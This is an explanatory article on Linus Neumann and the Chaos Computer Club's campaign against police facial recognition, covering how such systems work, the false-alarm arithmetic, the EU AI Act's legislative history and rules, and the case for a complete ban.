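# Linus Neumann and the Chaos Computer Club on the EU AI Act and biometric surveillance

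## Linus Neumann, the Chaos Computer Club and remote biometric identification

Linus Neumann is a German IT security consultant and a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Europe's largest association of hackers. He and the club want a ban on facial recognition in public places, without exceptions. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed on 13 March 2024, generally prohibits police from using it live but lists exceptions. The legal term for the disputed technique is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database.

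### Neumann and the record of his views

Neumann is a psychologist by training. He advises financial companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and has several times been an expert witness in committees of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, according to *Linus Neumann*, an undated profile by the speakers' agency London Speaker Bureau. He testified for the club on IT security, according to *Fun Facts*, visitBerlin's notice for a comedy news show in April 2026. Many Germans know him better from Logbuch:Netzpolitik, a weekly podcast on internet policy that he hosts with Tim Pritlove. The podcast had reached episode 559 by September 2026, *LNP559 Nur die Liebe zählt*, which Pritlove (2026) published with an uncorrected automatic transcript.

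Linus Neumann still speaks for the Chaos Computer Club. Reuter (2026), in *Droht uns die Kryptokalypse, Herr Neumann?*, introduced him as one of its spokespeople on 5 December 2026, in an interview for the German news site netzpolitik.org. But the club's annual report for 2025, *Geschäftsbericht* (Chaos Computer Club, 2026), does not list him among the board members.

Neumann's interviews are mostly about his trade. He told Reuter that a cipher can be broken in theory long before anyone can afford to break it in practice, and that the cost then falls each year until a laptop is enough. When Lüber (2026) asked him about cyberattacks on hospitals and companies in *Security means to reduce vulnerability*, Neumann answered that most attackers are not very skilled and exploit well-known mistakes, that AI helps both attackers and defenders, and that Germany should spend money on fixing weaknesses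 instead of on counterattacks.

Much less of Neumann's own wording on facial recognition is on record. The strongest source for his position is Marx and Neumann's *Private Daten schützen* ("Protecting private data"), a statement to the Bundestag dated 24 June 2024 on a reform of the Federal Data Protection Act. No remark of his from the AI Act negotiations of 2021 to 2023 has turned up.

Neumann signed the statement together with Matthias Marx, and it does not indicate who wrote which parts. The evening before the hearing, someone with the user name "linus" posted the Chaos Computer Club's *CCC calls for ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces* (2024). The user name suggests that Neumann put the text online, but the text is written on behalf of the club throughout and announces Marx as the club's expert. Heise online's *Data protection amendment* confirms that Marx then made the case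 in the committee room. Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief* (2024) is an open letter to members of the Bundestag that the CCC and other organisations signed on the day of the European Parliament's vote. It is good evidence of which organisations the club sides with, but weak evidence of Neumann's own views. The podcast does return to the subject in an episode from November 2026. Pritlove's *LNP564 Im Himmel regiert der liebe Gott* (2026) lists facial recognition by the Austrian police among the episode's topics.

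### The club and Matthias Marx

Wau Holland and others founded the CCC in West Berlin in September 1981. It became famous three years later, when members exploited a flaw in Bildschirmtext, the German post office's online service, to move 134,000 marks from a Hamburg bank to the club. They gave the money back the next day in front of the press. The operator had ignored their proof of the flaw and kept telling the public that the system was safe. Much of the club's later work follows the same pattern of breaking systems that an authority or company has declared secure and publishing the results.

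The CCC's work on biometrics also began with hacks, which showed that fingerprints and irises are poor passwords. In March 2008, to protest against biometric data in passports, it obtained a fingerprint of Wolfgang Schäuble, then the interior minister, and printed it in its magazine, with a copy on film that readers could use to fool a fingerprint scanner. Members later unlocked an iPhone 5S with a fingerprint they had photographed on a glass surface, and reported fooling the iris scanner of a Samsung phone with a high-resolution photograph and a lens.

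Cameras that search crowds raise a different problem, because they cause as much worry when they work as when they fail. The club has addressed this since at least the German federal police's trial of facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, whose results it attacked in print. In 2022 it published work on biometric data in Afghanistan, which Marx and Neumann cite to support their claim that nobody can secure such databases permanently. In August 2026 the club was dealing with a police bill in the state of Thuringia, the subject of its *Polizeigesetz* (2026). The bill would introduce facial recognition and software that scans people's behaviour.

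The Chaos Computer Club had 8,553 members in December 2025. According to its annual report, membership fees made up about €469,000 of that year's income of roughly €522,000, so it does not depend on companies or public grants. It pays a membership fee to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of organisations that lobbies in Brussels. In 2025 it gave grants to cover legal costs for a group campaigning against video surveillance and to support the fundamental-rights work of epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights organisation.

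Marx leads the Chaos Computer Club's work on facial recognition. He and Neumann work closely together, and the club listed both as presenters of its review of the year at its 2025 congress, but Marx has the longer public record on this subject, partly because he made himself a test case. *Omnipresent Biometric Surveillance* (Marx, 2024), a set of slides for a Hamburg meeting of software security specialists, describes his dealings with Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search engine for them. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back similar faces with the web addresses where they appeared, which may lead to a name, an employer or a dating profile.

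Marx used his right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to ask what data Clearview held on him. After a month, the company sent him the search results for his own face. After four months it sent results again, produced with a search image it claimed to have deleted three months earlier. Marx complained to the Hamburg data protection authority, which first replied that the GDPR did not apply to Clearview but later opened a review. Clearview eventually deleted his photographs, and the authority closed the matter without further measures, although Marx says it was known that the company had more pictures of people living in Germany. He told his audience that the GDPR works, but slowly, and that the AI Act, then weeks from its final vote, "will not come to the rescue".

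### From the camera to the alert

The AI Act's definition covers more than faces. *Keine Echtzeit-Überwachung durch KI im öffentlichen Raum*, by epicenter.works, describes a remote biometric identification system as an AI system that identifies people without their active involvement, generally at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Gait or body build would count too. Marx explains that such a feature is useful only if everyone has it, it differs enough from person to person, it stays stable as people age, and it is easy to capture. Faces are easy to capture because a camera can record one from across a station hall without the person noticing, whereas a fingerprint scanner needs the person's finger.

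In a live system, a camera delivers a stream of images. A program finds the faces in each image without identifying them, cuts them out, and rotates and scales them so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then turns each cut-out into a template, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it on many photographs of many people so that pictures of the same person yield more similar lists than pictures of different people. The individual numbers have no everyday meaning such as "distance between the eyes".

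The software then compares the new template with every template on the watchlist, the set of faces the system is searching for. Each comparison gives a similarity score. One common measure treats the two templates as arrows in a space of several hundred dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between them, so arrows pointing the same way score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. If the best score reaches a threshold set by the operator, the system raises an alert, and an officer sees the camera picture next to the watchlist picture and decides what to do. If the score is below the threshold, the software can discard the template at once. But it must first make a template for every passer-by whose face the camera catches, because only the comparison can show whether someone is on the watchlist.

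Unlocking a phone by face uses much of the same technology for a much easier task. The owner claims to be one particular person and looks into the phone from a convenient distance, and the phone makes a single comparison with a template stored on the device. Engineers call this verification, or one-to-one matching. If it fails, the owner types a code. Searching a crowd is one-to-many matching. Nobody has claimed an identity, most of the people in view are not on any list, and a mistake can lead police to stop the wrong person.

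### Live feeds and recordings

Such a search can happen in real time or retrospectively. In real-time identification, the system captures and compares biometric data without significant delay, as with a live camera feed, so officers can still reach the person on camera. Retrospective identification, which the AI Act calls "post" remote biometric identification, is run later on recorded material. Marx and Neumann name the two separately and want both banned.

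Austrian police use retrospective identification in routine work. *Polizei setzt in Österreich auf digitalen Bildabgleich*, an article in the newspaper Kurier, dates the country's use of the software to 2019. Police compare a picture of an unknown suspect with stored photographs. Either a bank or transport company has handed over the picture voluntarily, or investigators have seized it under the code of criminal procedure. A spokesman for the federal criminal police office told the paper that officers carry out the process individually for each case. The successes described in the article include a case from December 2011 in which the perpetrators had dressed as women.

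This is narrower than scanning a station, because it begins with a crime and one image. But the same software can also search hours of footage of everyone who attended a demonstration, and then it scans as many bystanders as a live camera would. Delay helps accuracy, because an investigator at a desk can check each candidate on a ranked list against other evidence, while an officer on a platform has perhaps a minute before the person is gone. However, people in the recording may be identified years later, with software that did not exist when they were filmed.

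### Why the threshold matters

Every system of this kind can miss someone who is on the watchlist or raise a false alarm over someone who is not. The false alarm rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system reports as a match. With the same software and camera, the operator can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. A lower match threshold catches more wanted people in bad light or at awkward angles, but it also flags more strangers who resemble them.

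To illustrate the scale, suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and ten of them are on the watchlist.

| Threshold | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 0.5% | about 500 | about 2% |
| Medium | 7 | 3 | 0.1% | about 100 | about 7% |
| High | 4 | 6 | 0.01% | about 10 | about 29% |

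If W wanted people and N others pass the camera, the system will find some fraction h of the wanted people and wrongly flag some fraction f of the others. The share of alerts that are correct is then hW / (hW + fN). In any ordinary crowd N is thousands of times larger than W, so fN tends to be much larger than hW even if f looks tiny. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a system as right about 99.9% of innocent passers-by even when nearly every alert officers receive from it is wrong.

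A longer watchlist also raises the false alarm rate. If a comparison between two different people produces a false match with probability p, and the list holds n faces, a passer-by's chance of matching at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming the comparisons are independent. With p at one in a million, the false alarm rate is about 0.1% for a list of 1,000 faces and about 9.5% for a list of 100,000. To reduce the rate for the longer list, the operator would have to raise the match threshold, and the system would then miss more people who are on the list.

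Kurier made a similar calculation for a station with an average of 179,000 travellers a day. At one error in every 1,000 comparisons, it arrived at 179 unfounded police checks daily. The calculation counts each traveller as one comparison and assumes that officers stop everyone the system flags. The result is closer to an upper estimate for that error rate than a forecast, because an officer who looks at the two pictures first will dismiss some of the alerts. The number dismissed depends on how alike the two faces are, and the software has already picked out the most similar ones.

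## The case for limited police use and the law it produced

The lawmakers who let European police use live facial recognition in some cases accepted much of what its opponents say about it. They gave their reasons in the law's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles and help courts interpret them. In recital 32 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), they call the technique "particularly intrusive". They write that it may affect the private lives of much of the population, "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from joining a demonstration. They add that its errors can discriminate by age, ethnicity, sex or disability, and that live use gives officers little opportunity to check a result before acting on it.

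### The argument for exceptions

Recital 33 nevertheless allows for searches that serve "a substantial public interest, the importance of which outweighs the risks". These searches concern victims of certain crimes and missing people, threats to life and terrorist attacks, and suspects in serious crimes. Speed matters in all of these cases. After a kidnapping, a live alert can bring officers to a train platform while the child is still there, whereas a recording searched the next day may show where the kidnapper changed trains.

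Another argument rests on EU law, which treats privacy as a right that legislators may restrict where necessary and proportionate. A ban without exceptions would settle in advance that the privacy of passers-by outweighs the life of a victim, however short the search and however certain the danger. The exceptions let a judge or another independent authority decide on the facts of each case.

A narrow search also causes fewer false alarms, because the false alarm rate rises with the length of the watchlist. At a station with 100,000 passers-by a day and one false match per million comparisons, a list of 1,000 faces causes about 100 false alarms a day, while a list of one face causes about one every ten days.

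Governments could add that the exceptions came with stricter rules than police already faced. Before the Act, police use of biometric data fell under Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and prosecutors. Article 10 permits such use where strictly necessary, with safeguards and a basis in law, but it doesn't list qualifying crimes or generally require police to ask a judge first. Recital 38 of the Act gives the new rules priority over Article 10 for live searches.

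The case is weak on evidence because Recitals 32 to 38 contain no figures on how many victims or suspects police have found with live searches, or how many they would have found anyway. It depends on how serious the situations are and on confidence that the approval procedure will keep the exceptions narrow. Neumann and the CCC reject the exceptions altogether.

### From the Commission's draft to Parliament's vote

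The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It prohibited police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces, except to find victims, prevent imminent threats and attacks, or pursue suspects. The suspected crime had to fall into one of the 32 categories listed in the EU's law on the European arrest warrant and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or an independent administrative authority had to approve each use, though in an emergency police could seek approval during the search or afterwards. The proposal allowed retrospective identification as a "high-risk" use, subject to technical and organisational requirements.

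June 2021 slides on the proposal, hosted by TU Wien, illustrate how far the exceptions reached. Their example of the prohibited practice is a system that checks all faces captured live against a database to identify a terrorist. Police could seek approval for nearly the same use under the exception for terrorist attacks.

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that EDRi, the CCC and other groups had launched in late 2020, wanted much more. In February 2021 it started a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must answer if a million people sign. The petition demanded a ban on "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" uses of biometrics that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance. It fell far short of a million signatures, but the campaign continued. EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), a 3 August response to the draft, built on its earlier paper "Ban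 Biometric Mass Surveillance". In the negotiations that followed, the coalition wanted lawmakers to delete the exceptions and extend the ban to recordings, private companies and public authorities other than the police.

The governments moved in the opposite direction. Council of the EU (2021), a paper on AI and internal security, acknowledges that some uses of AI interfere with fundamental rights but adds that AI "can do much good". On 6 December 2022 the Council unanimously adopted its position on the Act. It added threats to critical infrastructure and health to the grounds for a live search, and dropped the requirement that a threat be imminent. It also let governments add other crimes with a maximum sentence of at least five years, and excluded national security from the Act.

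In Parliament, the European People's Party (EPP), the large centre-right group led by Manfred Weber, argued for exceptions close to the Commission's. Its amendments would have allowed live searches to find a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, or to prevent a terrorist threat. They failed in committee on 11 May 2023 and again in the full chamber on 14 June, when Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

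Parliament's text banned anyone from using real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces, but police could search recordings with a court's prior approval if they were looking for a particular person in connection with a serious crime. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who led the work on the Act with the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, stressed the role of the courts and told Agence Europe, "for us it's balanced".

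### The governments' list of December 2023

Trilogue negotiations began on the evening of Parliament's vote. The bans and the police exceptions were still unresolved after four rounds, and the fifth ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. In *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* ("The member states' wish list"), Henning published the paper that the Council brought to the fifth round, which was headed "Prohibitions – final deal".

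The governments wanted to allow live searches for victims, threats and suspects, with a list of 19 crimes. They also wanted to let police use biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, political opinion, religion or sexual orientation if the characteristic had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. They proposed very few safeguards for retrospective identification. Users would have to notify the supervisory authorities that they were deploying a system, but would not need a court's approval for a search.

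Parliament's side was divided. Henning, drawing on reporting by the news site Euractiv, wrote that Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the social democratic group, apparently supported the Council's demands for a time, while Benifei apparently resisted. Parliament's negotiators eventually answered with their own list, which contained more prohibitions. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, told Henning that the governments seemed to want to promote some of the most foolish systems imaginable.

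The final law is stricter than the governments' paper in several places. It drops computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods from the list, leaving 16 crimes. After an emergency search, police must request approval within 24 hours instead of 48. They must also finish assessing the effects on fundamental rights before they start, whereas the governments wanted to let them postpone this in an emergency.

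But Parliament did not win every point. The governments' paper required approval from a court, while the final law also accepts approval from an independent administrative authority. The paper let the Commission open inquiries into how countries used live identification, a power that Article 5 omits. The paper also contained a clause, already agreed in draft, requiring two trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National legislators could exempt police from this check if they considered it disproportionate. The final law kept that exemption, although a false match matters most when police are the users.

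### The dispute over recordings

After the deal, the European Parliament announced in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, that police could use retrospective identification only to search for a person convicted or suspected of "a serious crime". It was still unclear which crimes counted. Matthias Spielkamp, the head of AlgorithmWatch, warned that experts would probably settle some questions while writing the technical text.

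That text came into dispute in January 2024. The rule in the adopted law omits the word "serious" and covers a person suspected or convicted of "a criminal offence". The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), a note of 26 January from the Council's presidency to the governments' ambassadors, does not mention a threshold of seriousness either. It says that police may obtain approval before a search or up to 48 hours afterwards, and describes the transparency duties as "limited". Critics saw this as a large retreat, because police could now be allowed to search station footage for a shoplifter.

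Parliament had, however, gained something compared with what the governments wanted in December. Their paper contained only a duty to notify, and the January text added an approval procedure and a ban on searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. In its note, the presidency says that all the police exceptions from the governments' latest mandate survived, and calls the fundamental rights assessment a "light version" that is "relatively easy to comply with". In return, the Council accepted that data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same conditions, would supervise high-risk police systems.

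The ambassadors endorsed the text on 2 February. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* quotes the law professor Douwe Korff, who said it contained only an "in-principle prohibition" with complex conditions and exceptions. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March and the Council on 21 May 2024, according to European Sources Online. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024).

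### What the law allows in real time

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing persons
- preventing a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to life or physical safety, or a threat of a terrorist attack that is either "genuine and present" or "genuine and foreseeable"
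- locating or identifying a person suspected of a crime listed in Annex II, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned

The wording on terrorism is the loosest part. A threat to life must be imminent, but a terrorist threat need only be genuine and foreseeable. A government that has kept its terror alert high for years might say that any large station or Christmas market meets that test. In the press release after the December deal, the threat was described as "specific and present". The governments' paper already contained the word "foreseeable", so the press release may simply have described the compromise too favourably.

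Annex II includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping and armed robbery, but also environmental crime and drug trafficking. The four-year test depends on the maximum sentence a court could impose, regardless of what the suspect is likely to receive. In Germany, ordinary drug dealing carries up to five years, so it would meet the test.

Under Article 5(5), police can rely on an exception only if their country has passed a law that allows live identification and specifies for which purposes and crimes. A country may allow only some of them, or none. Police must then complete the fundamental rights assessment and register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting, and national law must limit the time, place and people covered.

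Under Article 5(3), a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding must approve each use. It may do so only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the search is necessary and proportionate. In a justified emergency, police may start without approval if they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the request is refused, police must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Article 5 sets no deadline for a decision, so a search lasting one afternoon could be over before a judge has seen the request.

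Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. Police must report every use to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and to the data protection authority. These authorities report each year to the Commission, which publishes annual reports based on combined national figures, without sensitive operational data.

### Recordings, scraping and national security

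Article 26(10) governs retrospective identification by police. When they search for a person suspected or convicted of a crime, they must request approval beforehand or, even without an emergency, within 48 hours. A court or an administrative authority can give approval, but the administrative authority's decision must be binding and open to judicial review. Unlike Article 5(3), this provision does not require the authority to be independent.

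Police need no approval when they are trying to identify a possible suspect for the first time, as long as they rely on objective facts that can be checked and that have a direct connection to the crime. This exemption covers much of the routine work police want the software for, such as comparing a picture of an unknown robber with stored photographs, as the Austrian police do. Police must document each use in the case file and submit annual reports, which may combine several deployments. Every search must be linked to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person.

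The boundary between live and retrospective searches is therefore important, but the law does not set it in minutes. Short delays still count as real time, to prevent police from avoiding the stricter rules by waiting briefly. A search of last week's footage is clearly retrospective, but one that runs an hour behind the camera could be argued either way.

Article 5(1)(e) prohibits anyone, including police, from selling AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or surveillance footage, from putting them into service for this purpose, or from using them. Clearview AI collected its faces by untargeted scraping. This is the only point on which the Act comes close to what the CCC wanted, though the ban does not cover databases built in other ways, such as from police photographs.

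The ban does not cover private companies, which are subject to the GDPR instead. According to recital 39, data protection authorities have already prohibited some remote identification under the GDPR. The ban also does not apply at border control, which does not count as a publicly accessible space. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from the police rules.

The largest gap is for intelligence services. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The governments' December paper had explicitly excluded only military and defence systems, while leaving national powers over security untouched. Under the final wording, an intelligence service could run live identification at a station without the approvals required by Article 5. If police used the same system to pursue a robber, the Act would apply to that use under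 recital 24.

### One suspect, two searches

Suppose police are looking for an armed robbery suspect who they believe travels through a particular station. They have a good photograph and want to search the live cameras first. Unless the country has passed a law permitting live searches for armed robbery suspects, the ban applies and no judge can lift it. If such a law exists, police still need a completed rights assessment, a registered system and approval for this search, which might cover two entrances over three days. If they learn that he will arrive in twenty minutes, they can start at once and request approval later.

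The live search fails, so the police search last week's recordings to find out whom he met. They use the same software, the same photograph and footage from the same station, but different rules apply.

| | Live cameras | Last week's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| National law specifically allowing it under the AI Act | Required | Not required, though police still need a legal basis under data protection law |
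| Crimes covered | 16 listed types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any crime |
| Who approves | Court or independent administrative authority | Court or administrative authority subject to judicial review |
| Latest time to request approval | Before the search, or within 24 hours of starting in an emergency | Within 48 hours, even without an emergency |
| Exemption from approval | None | First identification of a potential suspect |
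| Notice to authorities | After each use | Annual report, and case records on request |

If the man had been wanted for stealing a bicycle, police could not have used the live cameras, but they could have requested approval to search the recordings. If they had not known who he was, they could have compared his face in the robbery footage with their stored photographs without asking anyone. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed Article 26(10) to December 2027, so EU law does not yet require even the approval in the right-hand column.

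A country can remove these differences by passing stricter laws. Articles 5(5) and 26(10) expressly allow this for live and retrospective searches, so Germany could ban both without breaching the Act. Marx and Neumann asked the Bundestag for such a ban in June 2024.

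## The case Neumann and the CCC make for a complete ban

On 24 June 2024, Marx and Neumann asked the Bundestag's interior committee to add a ban on both live and retrospective facial recognition to a government bill amending the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG). The bill contained no such ban and mainly changed the rules on credit scoring and on cooperation between data protection authorities. The request took up two of the seven pages they sent. They argued that searching for one person means scanning everyone, that police had repeatedly used the technology without a legal basis, that people who feel watched stay away from protests, and that nobody can keep biometric data safe permanently.

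Marx, not Neumann, spoke at the hearing that afternoon. He gave a three-minute opening statement and answered one question, according to the Bundestag's verbatim transcript, *Wortprotokoll der 80. Sitzung* (2024). The Greens had nominated him and Simone Ruf of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), which goes to court over civil rights. None of the ten experts defended police use of facial recognition. The conservative CDU/CSU's three nominees spoke only about other parts of the bill, so nobody told the committee what police would lose under a ban.

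### Scanning everyone to find one person

Marx and Neumann argue that limiting searches to serious crimes would not limit whom the cameras scan, because the software has to scan every passer-by to find one person. Police could always argue that they expect a serious criminal at airports and stations, some of which have several hundred thousand people a day. Marx and Neumann write that this would lead to permanent biometric surveillance of every passenger.

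If police are looking for 1,000 people over serious crimes, and each has a one-in-200 chance of passing through a large station on a given day, the chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Marx made a similar point to the committee, saying that at such places he has to assume a wanted person is always nearby.

However, the AI Act requires more than that. Police need a reason to look for a particular person, at a particular place and for a limited time, and near-certainty that some wanted person will pass is not evidence about any particular one. A judge who applied this strictly would refuse a standing search. The prediction is more plausible for terrorism, where a "foreseeable" threat is enough, or if judges approve requests routinely. Daniela Birnbauer, a lawyer at the Austrian firm Schönherr, feared such routine approval. In December 2024, before the Act's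 rules on live searches applied, she told Trautmann in *Mehr Sicherheit mit KI-Gesichtserkennung?* that courts would have to weigh each case by fairly unclear criteria and might fall back on stock phrases.

Defenders of the exceptions can also reply that the search does no harm to passers-by who are not on the watchlist, because the software deletes their templates within moments. Against this view, Ruf's written submission, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung* (2024), cites a December 2018 decision in which the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that an automatic number plate check intrudes on the rights of the person checked even when it finds no match. The court did not outlaw such checks, but it requires a precise law and a purpose important enough to justify the intrusion. A face is more personal than a number plate, so the test for scanning a crowd should be harder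 to pass, but the ruling leaves open whether a short search for a murderer would pass it.

Marx and Neumann's reasoning is weakest when police are searching for a victim. If police search for an abducted child's face at one station for six hours, they cannot prolong the search by saying that another criminal may turn up. The cameras still scan every passer-by, so an opponent of all exceptions has to argue that this scanning is unjustified even when it could help find the child. Marx and Neumann discuss only the exception for serious crimes and do not mention victims or missing people.

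### Police use without a legal basis

In Germany, police may seriously intrude on people's rights only where a statute allows it. Marx and Neumann accuse police of ignoring this rule. Their most recent example is from Saxony, where police used live facial recognition in public without telling the data protection authority. Saxon police had commissioned the system, which heise online identifies as PerIS, and Marx said officers ran it covertly from roadside vans. It became widely known only after a question in the state parliament. Police in North Rhine-Westphalia, Brandenburg, Baden-Württemberg, Berlin and Lower Saxony had secretly used the same technology.

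Ruf reports that Saxony passed a law on biometric identification in public places in 2019 but let it lapse after the first evaluation because the technology had not proved effective. For criminal investigations, police have cited a combination of general powers as their legal basis, such as those for long-term observation and for matching data. Ruf argues that none of these powers addresses facial recognition and that combining them does not make them precise enough.

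In another case, the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) gave pictures of about three million people from INPOL, the central police database, to the Fraunhofer Institute for Computer Graphics Research so that the institute could compare facial recognition products. Marx spoke of almost five million pictures at the hearing. Both figures are right, because the test used about 4.8 million portraits of about 3 million people, according to Fraunhofer IGD's *Evaluation of biometric systems for identifying individuals*. But Marx said the transfer took place "a few months ago", and the test report, Fraunhofer IGD's *Evaluierungsbericht IGD-EB-2019-01* (2019), is dated 20 December 2019.

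The institute tested four commercial systems, each of which returned 100 candidates for a human expert to check. The software was for retrospective searches and nobody scanned a public place, so the case is better evidence of weak oversight. The BKA did not involve the federal data protection commissioner in the project, and Marx and Neumann quote five requests for the results that the commissioner sent between April and August 2021. The BKA handed over the report on the day of the fifth request, twenty months after it was completed.

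The third case followed the G20 summit in Hamburg in 2017. Police ran software called Videmo 360 on a large collection of footage to find people who had committed violence during the protests. Marx and Neumann write that police processed the biometric data of more than 100,000 people without a legal basis and ignored a deletion order from Hamburg's data protection commissioner. They don't mention that a Hamburg administrative court held the order unlawful in October 2019, as DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019) reported. The commissioner, Johannes Caspar, still maintained that police had no justification for storing the biometric data of crowds of innocent people. The litigation went on until police had finished their investigations and deleted the database, and the court then closed the case.

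If police ignore existing limits, better enforcement may help more than another ban. Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, told the committee that even the gravest violations can continue for years once an authority sues, because he could not order immediate compliance. He asked for that power and for coercive measures against authorities that disobey. Marx and Neumann also wanted fines and coercive measures against public bodies, in addition to the ban.

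Eike Richter, a professor of public law at Hamburg's police academy whom the liberal FDP had nominated, gave a reason for having both. He said facial recognition in public was already forbidden "because and as long as" no law allowed it. But since this principle had not stopped the police, he said, parliament might need to spell out the ban, as it had done with torture in the code of criminal procedure. In the Bundestag transcript, Richter raises the possibility that lawmakers have a constitutional duty to do so, but then says that the conditions for such a duty are not met and that the choice is political. heise online reported that there could be such a duty.

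Ruf added that a judge could apply an explicit ban without first working through several general provisions. Such a ban would deprive police of the argument they used for PerIS, but it would not give Kelber's office any means of stopping them, so the coercive measures the club demands matter as much as the ban.

### The Südkreuz trial

Marx and Neumann also accuse the police of deliberately embellishing the results of the trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station. According to a Bundestag document, the federal police began the trial on 1 August 2017 and planned to test three systems on live video for six months. It ran until July 2018. Eireiner (2020) describes the setup in *Imminent dystopia?*. Three hundred volunteers supplied photographs for a mock watchlist and carried transponders, so police could check whether the software had noticed them passing. The cameras covered an entrance, an escalator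 and an exit. Each volunteer received a €25 voucher, and those who passed most often could win prizes such as an Apple Watch.

The interior ministry reported an average hit rate of 80% and one false alarm per 1,000 people, according to DW. Interior minister Horst Seehofer said the system had proved itself well enough for broad use. But Eireiner, citing the CCC, writes that the three systems' individual hit rates ranged from 12% to 65.8%, and that only combining them produced the higher figure.

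Combining systems is legitimate if police would do the same in practice, but it can also increase false alarms. If an alert from any one of three systems counts, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of passers-by, together they can wrongly flag up to 0.3%. A hit rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate for the same set-up.

The club put the false alarm rate at about 0.7%. At a station with 90,000 passengers a day, that would mean more than 600 false suspects daily, as AlgorithmWatch's *Atlas der Automatisierung* reports. Kurier used the ministry's lower rate of 0.1% but a higher figure of 179,000 travellers. The table shows how much the result changes with each assumption.

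| Travellers per day | False alarms at 0.1% | False alarms at 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 90 | 630 |
| 179,000 | 179 | about 1,250 |

Even by the ministry's own figures, most alerts would be wrong. If ten of the 179,000 travellers are on the watchlist, a system with an 80% hit rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate finds eight of them and raises 179 false alarms, so about 4% of its alerts are correct.

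The CCC also objected that the volunteers hardly represented the population in age, sex and origin. In his Hamburg slides, Marx went further, writing that the police had "manipulated" the results. The known criticisms support a milder charge, and none of them indicates that anyone falsified measurements. The ministry advertised its most flattering hit rate, and it had not specified beforehand what would count as success, as Eireiner notes. Ulrich Schellenberg, the president of the German Bar Association, complained in FIfF-Kommunikation (2018), a computer scientists' magazine, that the organisers published no interim reports and withheld technical details.

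The software in the trial is also at least eight years old. In FIfF-Kommunikation (2017), critics cited an earlier BKA test at Mainz station, which had failed partly because people did not look into the camera. But by 2024, Marx told the committee that make-up, ageing, grimaces and glasses no longer fool the algorithms so easily. Early in the AI Act negotiations, he had presented a paper bag at the European Parliament as the second-best protection against facial recognition, and said the best would be strict regulation.

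If Marx is right, the objection about false alarms is weaker than it was in 2018. At one false alarm per 100,000 people, a station with 179,000 travellers a day would have about two. Ruf still called the systems highly error-prone, especially for people who are not white and for non-binary and transgender people. But *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study she cites, tested software that guesses a person's gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a watchlist.

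More accurate software would not answer the objection about scanning everyone. A system that never made a mistake would still have to create templates of 179,000 travellers to find ten of them. It would also make it easier to follow the others, and Marx lists the permanent tracking of individuals' movements among the dangers. He and Neumann gave no error rates in their 2024 statement, so their case for a ban does not depend on the technology working badly.

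### Anonymity at protests

Marx and Neumann write that people who feel watched behave as they think others expect. They see a particular danger for anyone who wants to attend a demonstration anonymously. Marx gave the committee the example of someone who skips a protest against the far right for fear that police will record and store their face. Ruf also mentioned people who want to meet a journalist in confidence.

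Marx and Neumann cite no study of how many people stay away. The EU's lawmakers accepted in the AI Act's recitals that the effect exists, but its size is an open question. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric recognition systems* gives an extreme example from Russia, where police arrested people who had attended the funeral of the dissident Alexei Navalny after software recognised them in footage. A peaceful demonstrator in Germany faces a much smaller risk, and under the AI Act police may not search recordings without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

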